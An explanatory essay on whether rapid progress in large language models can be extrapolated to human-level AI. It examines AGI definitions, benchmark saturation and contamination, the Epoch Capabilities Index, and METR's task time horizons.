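# Can the Rapid Progress of Large Language Models Be Extrapolated to Human-Level AI?

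## What does the extrapolation to human-level AI assume?

Large language models (LLMs) are the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs are good by some measure. LLMs have improved quickly since the early 2020s. Many people infer that if the improvement continues, it will lead to human-level AI, meaning AI that can do almost everything a capable person can do with their mind. This inference is an extrapolation because it extends a trend beyond the existing measurements. How good it is depends on what these systems are, on what "human-level" means, and on a few assumptions that are rarely stated alongside the trend.

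### How developers train and run a language model

Training starts with prediction. Developers split a huge body of text into tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of a word), feed the network a passage, and have it assign a probability to every token that could come next. If the network gave probability $p$ to the token that actually came next in the text, its error is $-\log p$, which is near zero for a confident correct guess and grows without limit as $p$ shrinks toward zero. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that predicting the next word well takes grammar and considerable knowledge of the world. For example, a network needs something that works like knowledge of chemistry to complete "the boiling point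 of ethanol is" reliably.

A network with only this training continues text, which is different from answering a question, so developers add human feedback. People pick the better of two answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the LLM to favour answers that the second network rates highly.

The next stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, whose results a program can quickly mark right or wrong, such as code with tests. The model makes many attempts, the program marks them, and the training makes the successful ones more probable. Models trained this way write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) dates the explicit training of such reasoning to OpenAI's o1, which appeared in preview in September 2024. These later stages now account for a growing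 part of the progress, according to the International AI Safety Report, as summarised by heise online in *AI Safety Report 2026*.

An agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools, until a task is done. In 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that builds AI tests, ran a competition on its benchmark ARC-AGI-3. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and this one consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal. The winner of the first milestone prize built a small agent by wrapping a small open-source LLM in a program that turns the state of the game into Python variables. The model reasons, writes and runs code, takes an action, gets the result, and repeats these steps.

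The software around a model, which engineers call a harness, can greatly affect its test scores. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), recommends testing the system as a whole because outsiders often cannot separate the model from its tools. The paper acknowledges an awkward consequence, which is that the same model's intelligence then varies with its harness.

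The meaning of "LLMs will not get there" depends on what counts as an LLM. The term can refer to the 2022 recipe, a text predictor refined with human feedback, or it can also cover everything developers have since built on that recipe, including image training, reinforcement learning and the ability to run code. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra writes itself compact symbolic descriptions of each game, with its objects and controls. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), since he had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. An enthusiast who defines the term more broadly could count the same result as a triumph for LLMs. An objection that is right about the 2022 recipe may therefore have little bearing on the next product.

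### What counts as human-level

Most sources call the target artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but they define it differently. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares several company definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google defines it as AI at least as capable as humans "at most cognitive tasks", whether or not those tasks are paid work. Neither definition specifies which humans the AI should be compared with.

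*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores cognitive breadth out of 100, using a well-educated adult as the standard. It gives ten points to each of ten domains of ability from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on human ability tests. The score covers reasoning, mathematics and several kinds of memory, but not motor skill, touch or specialised economic know-how. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) also excludes robotics and requires roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks.

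Some older proposals did include physical tasks. The AGI Society's list has the coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must walk into an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. A language model without a robot fails this test, regardless of its ability in mathematics.

People could agree about what GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023, was able to do and still disagree about whether it was AGI, because they define AGI differently. Musser recounts that the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that year that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Fletcher and Khan report that Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI makes a similar claim about GPT-4 specifically. But GPT-4 scores 27 out of 100 on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues.

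Forecasts differ by decades depending on the target. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute part of that gap to the difference in target, because full automation requires businesses to deploy the technology once it has been invented. They also note that changes of wording alone can shift researchers' answers by ten to fifteen years.

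For an extrapolation from test scores, the cognitive definition is the fair target, since scores of software on mental tasks carry little information about hands or about how fast firms reorganise. (Yann LeCun, the best-known skeptic, objects to the word "general" itself, because he regards human intelligence as specialised.)

### The four conditions

Stated as an argument, the extrapolation goes from a rising line on a chart to human-level AI by way of four conditions:

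1. The trend is real. Measured performance has risen as the chart shows, and the rise is no accident of which models or tests somebody picked.
2. The score measures a general ability, and not just skill at the test.
3. The causes of the growth persist for long enough.
4. The measured abilities cover what human-level AI requires, or the missing abilities arrive too.

The chart that people extrapolate most often comes from METR, a research non-profit, and plots each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data with their own models. They do not challenge the exponential growth in time horizons, and they point out that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons. The growth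 appears only when the estimates are plotted against release dates, so it is not a product of the statistical method.

Equal steps along that line do not always mean equal increases in difficulty. In their refit, tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily on either side of that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, has a broader worry. As Fletcher and Khan present it, developers can "buy" performance on a known task with enough data or narrow optimisation, without the system becoming much better at learning new things. Burnell and colleagues want private test questions in varied formats for this reason, since a model's correct answers are weak evidence of ability if it saw them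 in training.

Whether the causes of progress persist depends partly on money and politics. Computing power has grown through better chips and heavier spending on them, and better algorithms have used it more efficiently. Fitted formulas called scaling laws relate inputs such as computing power to a model's prediction error. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis largely assumes that investment and improvement will continue. Their list of things that could stop them includes a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation. A trend in test scores contains no information about most of these.

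The last condition is easy to miss because a total score can rise while one of its components stays flat. On the scale proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57. A straight line through those two points reaches 100 around the start of 2029. But both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience, so there is no upward trend in that domain to extrapolate. As long as it stays at zero, the total cannot pass 90.

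The best reply comes from the same table. GPT-4 scored zero in four domains, and GPT-5 scored above zero in three of them, with 7 points out of 10 in on-the-spot reasoning, 6 in hearing and 4 in vision. So models do sometimes gain missing abilities, but someone had to add these, and two models are weak evidence for a general rule. Burnell and colleagues also find large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). The chart cannot show whether an ability is improving if nobody tests it well.

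The argument needs all four conditions to hold, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, ends up at about 41% for the whole argument. If any condition fails, the conclusion would need a different argument to support it, but human-level AI could still be possible, and even near.

### Why a straight line cannot rule out a plateau

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. On a logarithmic scale, equal factors take up equal distances, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes a typical extrapolation. It uses METR's estimates of the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, for ten GPT models between February 2019 and November 2025. It fits a straight line to the logarithms of these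 lengths and extends the line to the end of 2030. The fit can adjust only the line's starting level and slope, neither of which can represent a ceiling, so it could not have revealed one.

The usual formula for growth with a ceiling is the logistic curve, the simplest S-curve:

$$h(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $L$ is the ceiling, $k$ sets the speed, and $t_0$ is the midpoint, where the curve has reached half its ceiling and stops getting steeper. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula is approximately $L e^{k(t - t_0)}$, a pure exponential. The percentage by which the S-curve falls below that exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential. Nobody would see that gap on a logarithmic plot with ordinary scatter between models, yet the quantity can double only a little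 over three more times before it reaches the ceiling.

Ge and colleagues fitted a single S-curve to the METR data, using the 15 leading models up to November 2025. It fitted well, and its midpoint was 6 June 2025, already in the past. Its average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the S-curve, which has an extra free parameter and was fitted to minimise this error, while METR's line minimises error in the logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the data alone cannot rule out either shape. The plot that Nguyen and Fithian reproduce runs to May 2026 and still looks exponential, which is evidence against the single S-curve.

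Their more interesting proposal multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning training, on the grounds that reasoning needs a strong base model to work on. The fit puts the midpoint for base models in November 2024 and the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026. The second date falls just after the last model on the METR plot, so the plot can't be used to test it. They also prove that a product of several such curves grows exponentially while every technology is in its early phase, grows more slowly as each one matures, and flattens after the last midpoint. A long straight line on a log scale can therefore be the product of several S-curves, and extending it assumes that people will keep finding new technologies.

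The assumption that progress won't level off below human ability is uncertain but reasonable. Genewein and colleagues accept that growth in finite systems typically follows an S-curve. But they think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, since software can run faster, hold more in working memory and copy itself with everything it has learned. They also allow that the current approach may reach its limits by the end of the decade. The extrapolation would still hold if the ceiling were well above human ability, so the dispute is over where the ceiling is, and the early part of the curve is almost no guide to its height.

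### Fast progress and where it leads

People often don't distinguish the claim that capabilities are rising fast from the claim that this rise leads to human-level AI. The claim that capabilities are rising fast is about measurements and requires little more than the first condition and some confidence that the scores mean something, while the claim about human-level AI requires all four conditions.

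Someone can consistently accept that language models are progressing rapidly and deny that they will reach human level. ARC Prize recorded an enormous jump for Astra on its own benchmark but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Marcus thought Astra was a genuine advance, but expected it to do best where a program can check the answer and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. Someone could also think that the scores overstate the pace and that language models will still reach human level, only later.

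## How fast are test scores rising?

Benchmark scores are the main evidence that language models are improving quickly. They have risen so fast that most benchmarks stop being informative within a few years, which makes long-term trends hard to measure. Researchers have responded by writing harder tests and combining many tests into one scale.

### From MMLU to FrontierMath

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. The standard example is MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) review the published evidence and report that leading models score above 90% on it. They also cite an audit that found answer-key errors in 6.5% of the questions. A model that always gave the true answer would therefore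 score about 93.5%, so the last few points on MMLU are mostly noise. A score well above 93.5% would be reason to suspect that the model had seen the answer key.

GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, followed the same pattern. When it was created in late 2023, experts with PhD-level training scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, compares six recent models on GPQA's Diamond subset, and all six score between 92.6% and 96.0%. The same six range from 19.1% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has agents carry out tasks on a computer's command line. So the models differ a good deal, but their GPQA scores no longer reflect this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says benchmarks usually take one to three years to saturate.

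Epoch built FrontierMath, a private set of very hard mathematics problems, to last longer. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest part, was about 5% at launch in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%, that autumn. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On a revised version of the problem set, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 87.8%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, fourteen months after its launch.

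Because of the revision, the first and last scores are not strictly comparable, and the test has so few problems that each counts for about two percentage points. Neither caveat comes close to explaining a rise from 5% to 97.6%. But percentages are a poor measure of the speed of progress, because the same improvement in a model can add forty points on one test and none on another.

### How to put many tests on one scale

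Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out a way around this. They give each model $m$ an ability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$, measured in the same units, and predict the score from the difference between them:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve again, but with ability instead of time on the horizontal axis. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise with ability around that point. The more a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty, the shallower its slope.

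Suppose a benchmark has difficulty 2.2 and slope 3. The paper's estimate for GPT-4 is 1.60, so the formula predicts a score of $\sigma(3 \times (1.60 - 2.2)) = \sigma(-1.8)$, or about 14%. GPT-4.5, at 2.09, should get 42%, and GPT-5, at 2.65, should get 79%. If ability keeps rising by 0.55 a step, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, the next model scores 95% and the one after it 99%. The last three gains in ability are nearly equal, but they add 38 points, then 16, then 4. Someone who saw only the percentages would think that progress was coming to a stop.

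The abilities and difficulties have to be estimated from real scores, but few models have taken most of the tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Shared tests make up for the gaps. If one group of models took an old test and a middling one, and a later group took the middling test and a hard one, the middling test puts both groups on the same scale. A fitting program adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Many solutions would fit equally well, because shifting or stretching the whole scale doesn't change the predictions. To choose one, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

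The method estimates difficulty least reliably for the hardest tests. When nearly every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, its difficulty could be almost anything above the models' level. Ho and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. FrontierMath Tier 4 was among the hardest on their list, and models saturated it within a year.

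The fit doesn't use release dates, but when the paper plots the estimated abilities against them, the best models of each period improve along a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Extending the line for three years gives an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028, which is three times as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above GPT-4.5. The paper calls this forecast naive because it ignores whatever drives the trend. For instance, growth in computing power could slow, or AI could speed up AI research.

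Linear progress on this scale is still fast. On the invented benchmark above, a yearly gain of 0.55 multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{3 \times 0.55}$, or about five.

### What the index shows now, and whether growth has sped up

Epoch regularly updates a version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit in the paper equals about 24 ECI points, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year.

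Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by 23 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166, level with Fable 5.1, while Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.1's score had thus risen two points although the model had not changed. Epoch AI explains that such shifts are normal because all the scores are fitted jointly, so each new one can move the others. The uncertainty is also larger than the gaps between rivals. In the data of 1 September, the 90% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from about 159 to 164.

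The index also puts FrontierMath's leap in proportion.

| Model | Release | FrontierMath Tier 4 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 13% | 150 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 38% | 159 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 87.8% (revised set) | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% (revised set) | 166 |

Between March and June, the Tier 4 score rose by fifty percentage points, while the index rose by about four points. The test's steep slope explains some of the difference, and the revision of the problem set may explain more. Mathematics has probably also improved faster than other skills, since Lee gives Astra 170 on an index made only from mathematics benchmarks. A rise from near zero to near the maximum score in little over a year is compatible with steady progress in underlying ability.

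Growth seems to have sped up once, in 2024. Ho and colleagues found a break in their trend around April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. This was weak evidence on its own, because the ratio of 1.95 fell just short of their threshold of a doubling, and their method detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none. Later data have strengthened the case. Epoch AI finds that the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, while the best score among other models rose by 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. Because these periods overlap, the comparison is partly between kinds of model, not just between periods.

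Since then, the growth looks steady. Thirteen successive record-holders, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, lie close to one line. Epoch drew that line from data collected by 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release. The line predicted 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% prediction interval of 162 to 171, and Astra scored 166. The older line in the Rosetta Stone paper, converted to the index, was also close, at about 164 for September 2026. These extrapolations were short, a few months for one line and less than a year for the other, but both predate Astra's result. The newer line predicts about 169 for early December, with an interval of 165 to 175.

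The index supports the claim that models have kept improving at a steady, rapid rate, but it can't be used to predict when they will reach human level. Its two fixed points are AI models, it has no maximum, and Epoch warns that a value means nothing except in comparison with another. There is probably no single human score on it either, since a person's profile of strengths looks so unlike a model's.

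### Can one number describe a model?

The second condition of the extrapolation, that the score measures a general ability, has some statistical support. One number per model predicts scores fairly well, whereas it would predict them badly if skill at each test were separate. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, this single ability explains about 81% of the variation in results on average. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found two main components. One is roughly the general ability, and the other is called "Claudiness" because models from Anthropic's Claude family tend to be strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics.

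The exceptions matter more among the best models, where overall differences are small. Astra leads the general index but scores 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across academic subjects, OpenAI's own table lists Astra at 57.2% with tools and the older Claude Fable 5 at 63.8%.

September's progress looks quite different on another composite index, the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models. Astra scores 61.2, hardly more than the 60.9 of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and well below Fable 5.1's 65.7. Artificial Analysis did find large improvements on some of its tests, including one about factual knowledge, where Astra's hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%. A new model's measured improvement therefore depends a good deal on which benchmarks go into the average. The choice matters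 less over two or three years, because the gains have been so large on so many tests.

Agreement among the tests does not fill the gaps between them, however: a strong general factor shows only that the tested skills go together.

### Problems with no answer key

A model may score well on a benchmark because it has already seen the answers. The International Mathematical Olympiad avoids this problem because its questions are new each year, and Margondai and colleagues treat results there as some of the best evidence available. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems reached the silver-medal standard with 28 points out of 42, but experts had to translate the questions into formal language for them, and the systems needed days of computing. In 2025, Gemini Deep Think scored 35, a gold-medal result, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit.

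Open research problems are a harder test. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried an AI system called AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematics problems in 2025. It improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the remaining eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, but the breadth of the results was impressive.

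The results of 2026 are far more significant. Two of them came with Astra's release and concern the gaps between prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best theorem about small gaps was that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that bound to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved a term, unchanged for over 80 years, in a bound on unusually large gaps. The same month, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. This settled one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origins had circulated among mathematicians beforehand, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

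On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems that mathematicians had left unsolved. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 such problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

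About 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs as code, and a program verifies that every step follows from the ones before it. The program rejects persuasive but faulty arguments, which are what people fear most from a language model. People still have to confirm that the formal statement being proved means what they think it means.

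The best-known result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, came the following month. The hypothesis, from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function takes the value zero, and it limits how far the number of primes up to any size can stray from its expected value. In August an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove it, but the attempt raised a proven lower bound on the share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that he released only Lean code, without a paper. The next day the Lean community announced its "full confidence" in the proof, in a statement quoted in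 Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

Alpöge and Claude produced the proof together. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore evidence of what a very good mathematician can do with a very good model. The less famous October manuscripts are better evidence of what a model can do with little help.

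A smaller test in physics had a comparable result. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. It got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. This test did have an answer key, which was unpublished, but several answers that the researchers first marked wrong were correct, because Astra had found errors in the human solutions.

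### Which objections survive

Leaked test questions are a proven problem. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software projects. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which models had to name the faulty file from the text of the report alone. The models succeeded far more often for projects in the benchmark than for other projects, which suggests that they remembered the code. By some estimates, leaked solutions and weak checks have inflated SWE-bench scores severalfold.

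In a more recent case from OpenAI, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the older flaws might have been in the training data, OpenAI made a second version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and the score of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so leakage may not explain the whole drop. The perfect score was badly misleading as evidence that Astra had mastered the skill, but it correctly indicated that Astra was much better than its predecessor, since Astra succeeded about seven times as often on the newer flaws.

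OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48 in Tier 4, which raised concerns about cheating. Epoch AI withholds the other 20, so scores on the two groups can be compared. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, the opposite of what cheating would produce. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see and 42% of the withheld ones. Epoch AI found neither gap statistically significant. Astra missed only 2.4% of the revised set, so it must have solved nearly all the withheld problems too, unless the revision left very few of them.

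The new mathematics almost completely answers this objection. An open problem might occasionally have a forgotten solution in an obscure paper, but nobody will suggest that the Riemann hypothesis had one. When a proof comes with Lean code, errors in answer keys don't matter either, because Lean checks the proof without a key. Lean cannot show who had an idea first, so disputes like the one over Navier–Stokes need other evidence. The proofs also make it hard to argue that the rising scores reflect only skill at taking tests. If models had merely learned the habits of FrontierMath's problem writers, we would not expect them to start proving theorems in the same year that they saturated the benchmark.

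A large review cited by Margondai and colleagues found that nearly all the benchmarks it examined had weaknesses in how they defined the ability being tested or in whether their tasks represented it. Epoch has begun to grade benchmarks itself. In the batch that Mantell and Stewart report, it verified one, judged three to be flawed, and could not assess four others because too little information about them was public. A model's proof of a theorem does not make a poorly designed test of medical or legal skill any more reliable.

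It also doesn't help with the selection of what gets tested. Benchmark designers favour tasks that are quick to mark, because they have to mark them thousands of times. The ECI can only use tests that yield a score between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out those that rank models by comparing their answers with each other. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks in general cover only a small part of economically useful work. The new results make this imbalance worse. A Lean proof is extremely easy to mark, even when it is hard to find, so the most spectacular successes of 2026 come from the domain where a model can get the clearest signal that it is right.

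Leaks and easy marking exaggerate the trend only if their effect has grown, because inflating every model's score by the same amount would leave the slope unchanged. Developers do tune their models to popular benchmarks, and if they do so more each year, part of the rise doesn't reflect greater ability. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tune more aggressively than developers of proprietary ones. Still, results on the new ExploitBench, the withheld FrontierMath problems and the open problems also show gains, some of them larger than the index's. The rise is about as well established as anything in this field, but it remains unclear how far it extends beyond tasks with checkable answers. When Epoch gave six models work from its own office, none met the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra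 at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that this included the two models that top the index.

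## How long a task can AI complete, and how fast is that growing?

METR's 50% time horizon compares AI models with people, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index compares models only with each other. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the measure in March 2025. Horizons are expressed in minutes and hours, so anyone can extend the trend to estimate when AI will reach a horizon of a week or a working year. The reliability of that estimate depends on how METR calculates the horizons.

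### How METR measures a time horizon

Most published horizons come from a set of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which METR released in January 2026. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals who average about five years of relevant experience, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. Nguyen and Fithian report that a task typically gets about four human attempts. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours rather than the ordinary average of two and a half. For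 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate.

Next METR gives the model tools, usually runs it six times on each task, up to a limit on time and tokens, and records each run as a success or a failure. It then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success, $p$, from the human time, $t$:

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The slope $\beta$ sets how much those odds fall each time the task length doubles, and $\alpha$ shifts the whole curve towards longer or shorter tasks. At a 50% success rate the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are four to one.

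In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to METR's report, which *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes. These two points determine the curve, on which each doubling of task length multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57. This implies an 89% chance of success on a ten-minute task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour one.

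Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

### What a two-hour horizon means

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run alone. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they can often write a program in one go. A model with a two-hour horizon might therefore take half an hour to finish a task that takes a person two hours. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could share that work. METR's long tasks are meant to be hard to divide, like debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem.

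Tasks that take people about two hours evidently differ a great deal in how hard they are for a model, so a 50% success rate at that length doesn't mean a 50% chance on each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each task, six runs would all succeed on only one task in 64. Running GPT-5 repeatedly and keeping the best attempt would have helped only with the mixed third.

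The two hours are based on the pace of METR's testers, who had never seen the project before. METR therefore compares them with a new hire or a freelancer, and an employee who knows the code might need much less time for the same task. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR rated each task on sixteen kinds of "messiness", and the average score was 3.2, with no task above 8. METR found that agents do worse on the messier tasks, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to far shorter horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google.

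METR's well-known chart covers software tasks. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons themselves differed. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

### The record so far

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
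| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The first four rows are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. The Opus 4.6 estimate is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR and had expected horizons to take most of the year to reach 24 hours. Between these two publications, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less, and the first four rows predate it.

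The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because few tasks are long enough to challenge the newest models. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its task suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Opus 4.6 had already come close to that limit with an estimate of 12 hours, which Cotra did not take literally.

The March 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. TH1.1 gives a similar doubling time for the whole period, 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for models released before 2023. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 days (interval 107 to 161) on the new one. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89.

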